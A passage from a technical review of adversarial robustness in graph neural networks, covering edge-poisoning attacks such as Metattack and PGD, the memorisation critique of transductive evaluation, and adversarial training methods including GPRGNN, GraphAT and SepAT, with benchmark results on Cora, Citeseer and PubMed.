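Research on detecting false edges provides a second piece of evidence. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, trained link predictors on attacked graphs, hoping that the false edges would get low scores. They argue that this works when an attacker adds very few edges, because the trained model is then almost the same as one trained on the clean graph. With more false edges, the predictor can no longer distinguish them from real ones accurately enough. The formula above gives the same pattern, with a probability of 0.06 for a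 single false edge and 0.50 for fifteen similar ones.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training graph of the variational autoencoder in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*. Their method trains a surrogate on the clean graph, sums the attack loss over all training steps and uses the meta-gradient of the total to select which edges to add or delete. The autoencoder then trains on the changed graph. On three benchmark graphs, the attack reduced link prediction performance more than earlier methods did. This shows that poisoning works against such autoencoders, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from false targets and how much from message passing.

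However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the plain graph autoencoder was more robust than other link prediction models. Reconstructing false edges may therefore harm autoencoders without making them less robust than other models.

### Poisoning near labelled nodes

A supervised GCN uses edges only as input. Its training loss covers only the labelled nodes, and a two-layer network computes their predictions from nodes at most two steps away. A false edge far from every labelled node therefore has no effect on the weights, though it can still spoil predictions after training. An autoencoder that reconstructs all edges includes every false edge in its loss, so a false edge anywhere in the graph can affect its weights.

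Poisoning attacks make use of this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, counted where two attacks changed edges on Cora when 10% of the nodes were in the training set:

| Attack and budget | Between training nodes | Between training and test nodes | Between test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, 5% | 13 | 238 | 2 |
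| Metattack, 20% | 79 | 919 | 15 |
| PGD, 5% | 70 | 172 | 3 |
| PGD, 20% | 241 | 755 | 12 |

Nearly every change involved a training node, although only 19% of all pairs of nodes do.

Li and colleagues made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes one-way to find out which end mattered. The attack did more damage than the original when only the training nodes received messages along these edges, and much less when only the test nodes did. Most of the harm therefore came from what the model learned, and little from false messages at test time.

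This helps explain why Metattack's edges do much more harm than random edges between classes, a question Zügner and Günnemann left open. DICE spreads its changes over the whole graph, so the neighbourhoods of training and test nodes change in similar ways. A model trained on mixed neighbourhoods is at least partly prepared for mixed neighbourhoods at test time. If the attacker mainly changes the training nodes' neighbourhoods, the model learns a pattern that does not hold for the test nodes. Li and colleagues call this mismatch a distribution shift. As they expected, DICE did more damage on Cora when they made it concentrate on the training nodes.

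The best place to attack depends on the size of the training set. The next table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora when each attack changed 10% of the edges:

| Share of nodes in training set | No attack (%) | Metattack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 87.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 79.4 | 93.5 |

With half the nodes in the training set, Metattack spread its changes almost evenly between training and test nodes. With 90% in the training set, it shifted its changes towards the test nodes, which were now the smaller group. PGD kept changing edges around the training nodes and did almost no harm, presumably because so many other training nodes were unaffected.

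Two defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes also worked better when Li and colleagues applied them only around training nodes. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, an undefended GCN reached 60.3% accuracy. GNNGuard, one of the two defences, raised this to 72.0% when it filtered the whole graph and to 75.9% when it filtered only around training nodes. But restricting the filter also raised accuracy by a similar amount on the unattacked graph, from 78.5% to 82.6%, so most of the advantage probably came from keeping true edges around the test nodes. Still, if false edges around the test nodes had done much harm, keeping them should have lowered accuracy.

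*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) traces Metattack's preference for edges near labelled nodes to its meta-gradient. One part of the meta-gradient measures how changing an edge affects the predictions directly, and another measures how it affects them through training. The surrogate trains only on labelled nodes, so the part that goes through training favours edges near them. When Yoon and colleagues fixed the surrogate's weights, which removed this part, the attack changed more edges between unlabelled nodes.

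On Citeseer with a 5% budget, they found that about two thirds of PGD's changes added or removed an edge between two unlabelled nodes, whereas Li and colleagues found almost no such changes on Cora. The choice of attack loss may explain the difference. Li and colleagues report that attacks that maximise the loss on known labels concentrate on training nodes, while attacks that maximise the loss on predicted labels concentrate on test nodes.

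Yoon and colleagues also consider it a weakness that Metattack concentrates on labelled nodes and ignores most of the graph. Their attack trains the surrogate with a contrastive loss over all nodes, and they report that it does more damage than earlier attacks based on meta-gradients. This is compatible with the experiment on one-way edges, because most of Metattack's damage can come through training even if a few of the best available changes are away from the labelled nodes.

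Training the encoder without labels sometimes reduces the accuracy lost to changed edges. Shen and colleagues used Metattack to change 25% of the edges before training. On Cora, a GCN lost 15.8 points of accuracy and GraphMAE, which trains its encoder without labels, lost 10.4. On Citeseer, they lost 9.8 and 3.6 points. GraphMAE may have lost less because its training objective covers masked nodes all over the graph, so changed edges concentrated around labelled nodes influence it less. On PubMed, however, both models lost 11.8 points.

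Better node features also reduce the damage. If the features already identify the class, a model can classify nodes without fitting the edges as closely. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) replaced simple word features with representations from language models and trained 24 combinations of language model and graph network on poisoned graphs. These combinations lost a smaller share of their accuracy than models with the simple features, especially when the attacker changed many edges. The advantage did not depend systematically on whether the language models could have seen the benchmark's labels in their training data.

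### The memorisation argument

In adversarial training, the graph changes again and again while the model trains. At each step, an attack looks for a graph A′ within the budget that raises the current model's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that graph. For attacks on edges, the goal is

min_θ max_A′ Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(A′, X)ᵢ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes. The aim is to resist evasion attacks after training. Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered the success rate of their PGD attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% at a 5% budget, without reducing accuracy on the clean graph.

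Gosch and colleagues argue that results like this can give a false impression of robustness, because researchers obtained them in the transductive setting. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In the transductive setting, the training graph already contains the test nodes with their features and edges.
2. An evasion attack happens after training, so the defender has seen the clean graph.
3. Only the attacker changes the graph between training and testing.
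4. The defender can therefore store the clean graph and put it in place of whatever graph arrives at test time.
5. The model then makes the same predictions whatever the attacker does.

Gosch and colleagues state the conclusion as two propositions. Let f be any graph neural network and f̃ the same network with the stored graph. The first proposition is that

clean error of f = clean error of f̃ = attacked error of f̃.

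The stored graph thus makes any network perfectly robust without reducing its accuracy, even though the weights are as vulnerable as before. In the five-paper graph, the network would never process the attacker's two edge changes, so it would still classify paper 3 correctly.

The second proposition is that memorising also gives the best possible solution to the min–max problem, if the loss is the number of misclassified test nodes. The proof takes three steps:

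1. The attacker is free to change nothing, so no model's attacked error can be lower than its clean error.
2. The lowest attacked error that any ordinary network can reach is therefore at least as high as the lowest clean error.
3. A network with the lowest clean error, combined with the stored graph, has an attacked error equal to that lowest clean error. No ordinary network can do better.

The propositions describe an ideal case, since ordinary training has no access to the test labels and rarely finds the best weights. They show that a perfect score in this setting would not be evidence that a model can cope with false edges, but they do not show whether real networks gain their robustness in this way.

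Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graphs, all of which used the transductive setting. The argument fails in the inductive setting because the defender has no stored copy of the new nodes and their edges.

### Self-training and the results on Cora

A neural network has no built-in copy of the graph, but self-training gives it much of the same information. Xu and colleagues first trained a model normally, then trained a new one on its predicted labels as well as the known ones. With adversarial training, the goal becomes

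min_θ max_A′ [ Σ_labelled ℓ(f_θ(A′, X)ᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_unlabelled ℓ(f_θ(A′, X)ᵢ, ŷᵢ) ],

where ŷᵢ is the class that the first model predicted from the *clean* graph.

The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the new model trains on mostly correct labels for the same nodes that the attacker will later target.

To separate the effects of self-training and adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with neither method, with each alone, and with both, then attacked each version. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training. Adding adversarial training improved it only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with a smaller training budget, and on Citeseer.

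This explains most of the improvement that researchers had credited to adversarial training, but it does not prove that the GCN had memorised anything. Self-training also provides more training examples, which could help a model in legitimate ways. Gosch and colleagues found clearer evidence of memorisation in a more flexible model, GPRGNN. It first computes a vector for each node from that node's own features, using an ordinary neural network. It then combines the results of zero to ten rounds of message passing:

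softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H ).

H contains the vectors from the first stage, and training sets the numbers γ₀ to γ₁₀. If all except γ₀ are zero, the model ignores the edges. A GCN cannot do this because each of its layers averages over neighbours.

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN using predicted labels and an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contained. The table shows its accuracy before and after attacks with the same budget. FGSM is a greedy attack that changes one edge at a time.

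| Graph | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | PR-BCD (%) | FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Cora-ML | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

The model lost at most 1.4 points, even though the attacker could make over 5,000 changes on Cora. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy quickly.

A model without any information from the edges would probably not reach these accuracies. A network that used only the words and the 140 known labels reached 55.1% on Cora. GPRGNN could reach 82% because the first model had already used the clean edges to predict a class for each test paper, so GPRGNN only had to learn which words went with which predicted class. The attacks left the words unchanged, so GPRGNN could still predict the classes it had memorised.

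Some of this may be real learning from additional examples, which would also help with new papers. Testing on nodes that were absent from training can separate the two, and in the inductive setting GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora fell from 79.9% to 66.3% after adversarial training and a 25% attack. (The training budget there was only 20% of the edges, so the comparison is not exact.)

A strong training attack can also teach the model to ignore edges that still contain useful information. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that adversarial training still requires a node's old label after edge changes have altered its most likely class, as they did for paper 3. The model then learns to disregard the node's neighbours, which makes it over-robust. Such cases are common when the attack budget is as large as the whole graph.

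### Fixed graphs and changing graphs

One objection is that some real graphs are fixed. For example, the owner of a closed archive of papers may know the topics of some papers and only want to fill in the rest. No new papers will arrive, so a model that memorises the archive is enough. On this view, memorisation is a sensible defence and the transductive setting describes a real task.

Gosch and colleagues reply that robustness to changes after training is most relevant when the data can also change naturally. In a closed archive, the owner can compute all predictions once and keep them. Any later change to the graph is suspicious, and the owner can ignore it without loss, so adversarial training is unnecessary. An attacker could still poison the archive by changing it before training, and the owner would then have no clean copy to restore.

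A social network gains accounts and connections every day, and some of these may come from an attacker. Restoring an old copy of the graph would remove the real additions along with the false ones, so the model would keep predicting a user's old community even after the user had joined a different one. The defender needs a model that resists false changes but still responds to real ones, and a test in which every change is false cannot measure how the model responds to real changes.

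A stored graph fails for the same reason even without new nodes. In Gosch and colleagues' formal version of the inductive setting, existing nodes can also change their features and edges over time.

The objection therefore supports using the transductive setting for poisoning or for labelling a closed graph, but it gives little reason to compare defences against evasion attacks in that setting, since storing the graph would beat every defence.

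### Robust overfitting

Research on images has found another form of overfitting in adversarial training, called *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test images rises at first and then falls as training continues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports this for several methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One of them, TRADES, ended with an error of 50.6% on attacked test images, higher than earlier in training. The best robust model therefore comes from partway through training. In ordinary training, by contrast, the error on clean test images usually keeps falling.

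Nobody seems to have published a comparable curve for graph neural networks. Gosch and colleagues train for up to 3,000 rounds, regularly attack the validation nodes and keep the model with the lowest loss on the attacked graph. They stop training after 200 rounds without improvement. This is a reasonable precaution against overfitting, but it means we cannot tell from the final results whether, or by how much, robust accuracy would have fallen without it.

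The transductive setting could also hide overfitting. If the training data includes predicted labels for the test nodes, a model that fits the training data more closely also fits the test nodes more closely. Robust accuracy might then keep rising even as the model got worse on new nodes. To detect this, an experiment would have to use the inductive setting, continue training well past the best point and record accuracy under a fresh attack at regular intervals.

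The available results on graphs are more about the gap between training and test accuracy. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes robust training against changes to node features. When the number of allowed changes rose from 12 to 48, accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 87%, while test accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 68%. On PubMed, robust training lowered accuracy on the labelled nodes to the same level as on the unlabelled nodes. In these experiments, robust training made the model fit its known labels less closely.

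In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat perturbed graphs as extra training data and argue that this reduces overfitting. They add random or adversarial changes to the representations in every layer and report better accuracy and robustness on several datasets.

Both effects can occur in the same model. Changing the edges at every step makes it harder for the model to fit the labels by relying on particular neighbours. But a flexible network can still memorise each node's features together with a predicted label, because those features stay the same throughout training.

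## Adversarial training of graph neural networks

Adversarial training seeks the weights that minimize the loss on the most harmful graph within the budget. The search for that graph is an evasion attack on the current model. Since such attacks only approximate the worst case, training alternates between an attack and a small change to the weights.

### One training step

Gosch and colleagues first train the model normally for ten rounds, which makes training more stable. They then repeat three steps:

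1. Starting from the clean training graph, run 20 steps of PR-BCD or LR-BCD against the current model.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked graph and take one gradient step on the weights.
3. Discard the attacked graph.

They also attack the validation nodes in every round to decide which weights to keep, so each weight update requires about 40 attack steps. The final test uses a stronger attack than training did, running for 500 steps.

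One step on the five-paper graph shows what the weights learn. Suppose that paper 3 is the only labelled paper, that the attacker may change one edge, and that the layer has no ReLU. The most harmful change is the false edge between papers 3 and 5. It raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.29 to 0.51. The table shows the weights of the "neural networks" output after one gradient step with a learning rate of 1:

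| Weight | Before | After a step on the clean graph | After a step on the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neuron" | 1 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| "Prime" | −1 | −0.93 | −0.79 |

Both steps strengthen "neuron". The step on the attacked graph also weakens "prime" much more, because that word now reaches paper 3 from a false neighbour. The loss on the attacked graph falls to 0.31. The next round needs a new attack, since the most harmful edge depends on the weights. (If papers 4 and 5 had labels too, they would push the "prime" weight back.)

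Searching for edges to change makes adversarial training computationally demanding. Gosch and colleagues note that the 2019 method of Xu and colleagues, which adjusts every pair of nodes, would need several terabytes of memory on the arXiv citation graph. LR-BCD needs less than 20 GB on the same graph and takes about ten seconds per round.

### Perturbing features and hidden representations

Features and hidden representations can change by small amounts, so a single gradient gives a usable direction and no search over pairs of nodes is necessary. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, used this for node features. Their method, GraphAT, adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

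β Σᵢ Σⱼ d( f(xᵢ + rᵢ), f(xⱼ) ), where j runs over the neighbours of i.

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions, and rᵢ is the change of length at most ε that makes the prediction for node i differ most from those for its neighbours. GraphAT estimates rᵢ as εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of that difference. The term uses no labels, so it covers every node, and it adds about one backward pass and one forward pass per round.

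GraphAT raised a GCN's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora. When Feng and colleagues perturbed the features at test time, the standard GCN lost 21.1% of its accuracy on Citeseer and the GCN trained with GraphAT lost 4.1%. On Cora the losses were 6.6% and 1.6%. These tests used only the kind of perturbation that GraphAT trains on.

GraphAT also assumes homophily, since it pulls the predictions of connected nodes together. It would pull just as strongly across a false edge in the training graph as across a true one. Yang and colleagues tested several training methods on clean graphs, including one labelled VAT that appears to be an extended version of GraphAT. VAT raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.3% to 88.4% but lowered it on the heterophilous Squirrel graph from 50.7% to 27.9%. Adversarial training on edges lowered accuracy on Squirrel to 39.0%.

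Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, perturbed the output of the first layer, H₁, which already combines features and edges. For a two-layer GCN they add a multiple of

max_ζ ‖Â(H₁ + ζ)W₂ − ÂH₁W₂‖² = max_ζ ‖ÂζW₂‖²

to the loss, where W₂ is the weight matrix of the second layer and each row of ζ has a length of at most ε. An inner loop searches for ζ, and then the weights take one step. On Cora this increased the time per round from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. Clean accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora and from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer, and stayed about the same on PubMed.

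The right-hand side contains neither X nor the first layer's weights W₁. This is a weakness because if training halves W₂ and doubles W₁, a ReLU network makes exactly the same predictions on every graph, but the penalty falls to a quarter. Penalising large weights in general reduces the benefit of this rescaling, but the original penalty still measures robustness only loosely.

Yang and colleagues proposed PerturbEmbedding, which adds a perturbation to the hidden representations of every layer, although in their experiments with GCN and GAT they perturbed only the first layer's output. The perturbation is either random noise or the output of a second network trained to raise the loss. In tests of three architectures on seven graphs, random noise gave higher clean accuracy in 11 of the 21 combinations and adversarial perturbations in the other 10. Much of the gain in clean accuracy therefore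 seems to come from training on varied data, whether the variation is random or adversarial.

### Feature changes as substitutes for false edges

Perturbing continuous values would be an attractive shortcut if it also protected a model against false edges. Yang and colleagues support this idea with a short piece of algebra. If an attacker changes Â by ΔÂ, the first layer computes, before ReLU,

(Â + ΔÂ)XW = ÂXW + ΔÂXW.

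The false edge therefore has the same effect as adding ΔÂXW to the hidden representations, and a feature change ΔX has the same effect as adding ÂΔXW. Both are special cases of perturbing the hidden representations, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of perturbation covers all other perturbations.

The algebra is correct for one layer, but it does not limit the size of the feature change. In the five-paper graph, the false edge between papers 3 and 5 moves the averaged features of paper 3 by 29% of their length and those of paper 5 by 39%. To reproduce the edge's effect on all five papers by editing features, an attacker has to solve ÂΔX = ΔÂX. The smallest solution has a total size of 1.92, while X has a size of 2.24. Reproducing the effect on paper 3 alone takes a change of 0.45. One false edge in this graph corresponds to a large feature change, although its effect would be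 smaller on nodes with many neighbours.

A limit of ε on the change at each node allows small changes everywhere, whereas a false edge makes large changes at a few nodes. A larger ε would cover the false edges, but it would also include many changes that no edge could cause, and resisting those would reduce the model's accuracy. A false edge also acts again in the second layer, where Jin and Zhang's training method still uses the clean Â.

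Jin and Zhang provide the best evidence for the shortcut. They attacked 100 test papers in Cora with Nettack, making one to ten changes per paper. Training on hidden perturbations clearly lowered the attack's success rate, including when Nettack changed only edges. But Nettack chooses its changes using its own linear surrogate model, not the defended model's weights. The result therefore shows that hidden perturbations give some protection against false edges, but not how much would remain against an attacker who knew the defence.

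### Learnable diffusion

A model can learn to resist false edges only if its architecture lets it change how it uses edges. Each layer of a GCN averages over neighbours with weights set by their degrees, and training cannot change those weights. GPRGNN, the model that memorised its training nodes in the transductive tests, takes a weighted sum of the results of zero to ten rounds of message passing and learns the weights, γ₀ to γ₁₀. In this approach, called learnable diffusion, training sets the weight given to a node's own features and to nodes at each distance. APPNP, an earlier model, uses the same sum with fixed weights. In the version that Gosch and colleagues tested, γ₀ is 0.10 and γ₁₀ is 0.35, however unreliable the edges are.

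A smaller example shows how adversarial training uses this freedom. Suppose a model scores a paper as γ₀x + γ₁m, where x is the value of the paper's own words and m is the average value of its neighbours, and classifies the paper correctly if the score is positive. Each paper has four neighbours, all with the value 1. Three quarters of the papers have x = 1, and the rest have misleading words, with x = −1. An attacker who may change two edges per paper adds two false neighbours with the value −1, which lowers m to 0.33. With eight changes, the attacker can replace all four neighbours with false ones, which lowers m to −1.

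| Weights (γ₀, γ₁) | No attack | Two changes | Eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training against the first attacker gives the second row, where the model relies on a paper's neighbours even more than before, because four true neighbours still outweigh two false ones. Training against the second attacker gives the third row. The neighbours' average is always wrong during this training, so the model does best by relying on the words. It then misclassifies every paper with misleading words, even without an attack.

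Gosch and colleagues found a similar difference in GPRGNN. They trained it once with PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of changes, and once with LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its degree. After PR-BCD training, the largest weights were γ₀ and γ₂, followed by γ₄, while those for odd numbers of rounds were close to zero. They interpret this as the model relying mainly on each node's own features, since two rounds can carry a node's information to a neighbor and back. After LR-BCD training, the model still used the wider graph. They saw this difference on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed.

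The same change appears in the model's spectral filter. An ordinary GPRGNN acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps what neighbouring nodes have in common. PR-BCD training turned it into a high-pass filter, which emphasises how a node differs from its neighbours, while LR-BCD training kept the general low-pass shape.

### Results on new nodes

Because a model can memorise its test nodes in the transductive setting, Gosch and colleagues tested adversarial training in the inductive setting. They removed the validation nodes and the test nodes, which made up a tenth of all nodes, from the training graph. They also used self-training, but predicted labels only for nodes in the training graph, so these labels leaked no information about the test nodes. The training attacks could change 20% of the edges.

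The next table shows accuracy on Cora-ML after LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and ChebNetII is another learnable diffusion model, with a different set of polynomials.

| Model | Ordinary training (%) | Self-training (%) | Self-training and adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
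| GAT | 27.1 | 31.5 | 59.2 |
| APPNP | 55.5 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| ChebNetII | 55.5 | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| GPRGNN | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 25.9 points more than the ordinary GCN. Changing the architecture accounts for 8.5 of these points, self-training for another 8.5 and adversarial training for 8.9. The 17.4-point difference between the ordinary GPRGNN (57.0%) and the adversarially trained one (74.4%) is about twice the gain from adversarial training alone, because it includes the gain from self-training.

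The benefits of adversarial training and learnable diffusion weights also depend on each other. Adversarial training added only 3.6 points to a self-trained GCN. APPNP differs from GPRGNN mainly in having fixed diffusion weights, and the gap between the two was 1.5 points after ordinary training and 13 points after adversarial training. Learnable weights therefore help most when the training data leads the model to adjust them.

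Flexibility alone does not guarantee robustness. ChebNetII can represent much the same filters as GPRGNN but scored 11 points lower. It also scored two points below a GCN-like model with the Soft Median, a robust average, which reached 65.5% without self-training or adversarial training. On Cora, ChebNetII's clean accuracy after LR-BCD training varied widely between data splits, so it may be harder to train.

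The benefit of adversarial training over self-training also varied between graphs. Under the same attack, it added 2.4 points to GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora, 6.4 on Citeseer and 12.9 on PubMed. Each figure is an average over only three splits, with standard errors of up to about four points, so the gain on Cora could be due to chance. Adversarial training hardly changed clean accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 83.3% compared with 83.5% for the ordinary GPRGNN.

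Accuracy losses were larger on heterophilous graphs. The same attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Squirrel from 42.0% to 15.8%. GPRGNN's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.4% without adversarial training and from 37.8% to 33.8% with it.

The arXiv graph separates the two kinds of training in another way. Every node in its training set has a label, so there was no self-training. Here Gosch and colleagues trained against attacks on 5% of the edges:

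| GPRGNN on arXiv | No attack (%) | LR-BCD, 10% of edges (%) | PR-BCD, 10% of edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.9 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| Trained with LR-BCD | 70.9 | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| Trained with PR-BCD | 70.3 | 52.7 | 44.4 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about a point at best and sometimes lowered it. Training with PR-BCD reduced accuracy under PR-BCD attacks by almost six points. In a separate comparison with a 10% training budget, Gosch and colleagues report that an attacker needed twice as many changes to push the model's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges. When accuracy falls slowly as the attack grows, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in the number of changes, so this gain may not be much larger than the one-point gain.

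### Transfer between edge attacks

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so it matters whether training against one attack also helps against another. Gosch and colleagues tested this on Citeseer by training with one attack and evaluating with both. The attacks in the table changed 25% of the edges:

| Model | Training | No attack (%) | LR-BCD (%) | PR-BCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
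| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | Self-training only | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| GPRGNN | With LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | With PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Compared with self-training, training with LR-BCD added 3.3 points under PR-BCD attacks, about half the gain from training with PR-BCD itself. Training with PR-BCD added 4.8 points under LR-BCD attacks, three quarters of the gain from training with LR-BCD. Much of the protection therefore carried over from one attack to the other, but this is an easy test of transfer because both attacks use the same gradient search and differ only in which changes they allow.

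Models trained with PR-BCD also did better under two other edge attacks on Citeseer. With 25% of the edges changed, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8% under projected gradient descent, and from 70.9% to 73.1% under DICE, which chooses its edges mostly at random. These comparisons do not separate the effect of adversarial training from that of self-training.

On Citeseer, GPRGNN was most accurate against each attack when it had trained on that attack, and Gosch and colleagues use this result to argue that defenders should choose the permitted changes to suit the application. On Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, however, PR-BCD training gave higher accuracy than LR-BCD training under both attacks. On Cora-ML, accuracy under LR-BCD was 76.7% after PR-BCD training and 74.4% after LR-BCD training, while accuracy under PR-BCD was 69.0% and 60.8%, respectively.

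The attack that led the model to ignore a node's neighbours thus often produced the better robust accuracy. This is not very surprising, because a model that ignores the edges is unaffected when they change, and robust accuracy does not count it as an error when the model misses a real change in a node's class. Ignoring the edges should lower clean accuracy, as it does in the example with misleading words. However, the largest difference was only 2.6 points, on Cora.

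Self-training may explain why so little accuracy was lost. As in the transductive tests, the final model can learn from the predicted labels which words go with which class, then apply this to new papers without using their edges. The results for the four smaller citation graphs do not include a self-trained network that ignores edges, so it is difficult to tell how much of the robust accuracy comes from using edges more carefully and how much from using them less.

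### SepAT: a formula in place of the search

Mafi and colleagues avoid the inner search altogether for attacks on features. Their separation principle gives the feature change ΔX* that moves a linearised GCN's output furthest. Their training method, SepAT, adds

(α/n) Σᵢ [ ‖f(X + ΔX*)ᵢ − f(X)ᵢ‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*)ᵢ − f(X)ᵢ‖² ]

to the usual loss, where the sum runs over the n labelled nodes. The term includes both signs because a network with ReLU responds differently to each.

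The amounts at each node depend only on its degree, so SepAT calculates them once. The feature direction w depends on the weights, which change during training, so SepAT updates it every round with one step of power iteration. This step multiplies the previous w by the weight matrix and its transpose, then rescales the result. It takes very little computation compared with the 40 gradient steps of a typical PGD attack. SepAT increases the size of ΔX* from zero to its full value over the first 50 rounds, because training became erratic when Mafi and colleagues applied the full penalty from the start.

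They then attacked the trained models with SepAttack at a budget of 10:

| Graph | Clean, GCN (%) | Clean, SepAT (%) | Attacked, GCN (%) | Attacked, SepAT (%) | Average gain over five budgets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 23.4 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 | 15.1 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 1.6 |

The attacked figures, which Mafi and colleagues call worst-case accuracy, cover only the worse of the two signs of SepAttack, the exact change that SepAT trains against. They acknowledge that they did not try adaptive attacks in other directions. PGD would be an obvious choice, since it did more damage than SepAttack to undefended GCNs on all three of these graphs.

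The small gain on PubMed is hard to explain. Mafi and colleagues suggest that SepAT protects only against the feature direction w, while most of the damage on PubMed depends on how the attack distributes its changes over the nodes. But ΔX* contains both the direction and the distribution, so SepAT already trains on that distribution. Another possible reason is that the penalty covers only labelled nodes, which make up 5.2% of the nodes on Cora, 3.6% on Citeseer and 0.3% on PubMed. The gains follow the same order, but nobody has tested this explanation.

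The undefended accuracy of 16.0% on Cora also needs explaining, because SepAttack with the same budget lowered a GCN's accuracy only to 65.4% in another experiment on Cora in the same paper. The two experiments used different training sets, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 50 points. The features may also have been scaled differently. Researchers who use the standard split often divide each Cora paper's word entries by its number of words, which would shrink the feature matrix to a size of about 12. A budget of 10 would then be nearly as large as the features, and SepAT's gain would reflect resistance to changes far larger than an attacker could plausibly hide.

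## Adversarial training and purification in graph autoencoders

Adversarial training also works without labels, because an attack on a graph autoencoder can raise the reconstruction loss instead of a classification loss. In research on autoencoders, "adversarial" also has a second meaning. The adversarially regularised graph autoencoder, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2018, has an extra network, called a discriminator, that learns to tell the encoder's codes from random samples of a normal distribution. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator classifies as random samples. This pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, much as the Kullback–Leibler term does in a variational autoencoder. Adversarial regularisation does not change the graph, so unlike adversarial training on perturbed edges or features, it does not prepare the model for attacks.

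### Perturbing the input of an autoencoder

Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training*, trained plain and variational autoencoders to minimise

L(A, X) + λ KL( P(Z | A′, X′) ‖ P(Z | A, X) ).

L is the usual loss on the clean graph, Z is the codes, and A′ and X′ are perturbed inputs that raise L. The second term penalises codes that change when the input changes. In the variational version, if a node's code keeps the same spread s and its mean shifts by a distance m, the divergence is m²/(2s²). With λ = 4, used in most of the experiments, a shift of m = s adds 2 to the loss.

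The attack takes a single gradient step, and training alternates between perturbing edges and perturbing features. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of limit on the feature changes. For link prediction on Cora, the L2 limit lets each paper's feature vector move by up to 30% of its length, while the L∞ limit lets each entry change by up to 0.001.

The edge perturbation is unusual because it only reweights existing edges and never adds or removes any. It multiplies the adjacency matrix A by a matrix of weights, entry by entry, so a zero in A stays zero. On Cora, the L∞ limit keeps each edge weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the L2 limit keeps every weight change below 0.1.

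The table gives the results with the L2 limit. Clustering scores are normalised mutual information.

| Test | Plain, ordinary training | Plain, adversarial training | Variational, ordinary training | Variational, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link prediction AUC (%), Cora | 90.6 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Link prediction AUC (%), Citeseer | 88.0 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Link prediction AUC (%), PubMed | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
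| Clustering, Cora | 0.449 | 0.508 | 0.423 | 0.505 |
| Clustering, Citeseer | 0.280 | 0.363 | 0.284 | 0.351 |
| Clustering, PubMed | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.332 |
| Anomaly detection AUC (%), Flickr | 80.2 | 84.9 | – | – |
| Anomaly detection AUC (%), BlogCatalog | 82.9 | 84.7 | – | – |
| Anomaly detection AUC (%), ACM | 72.5 | 74.2 | – | – |

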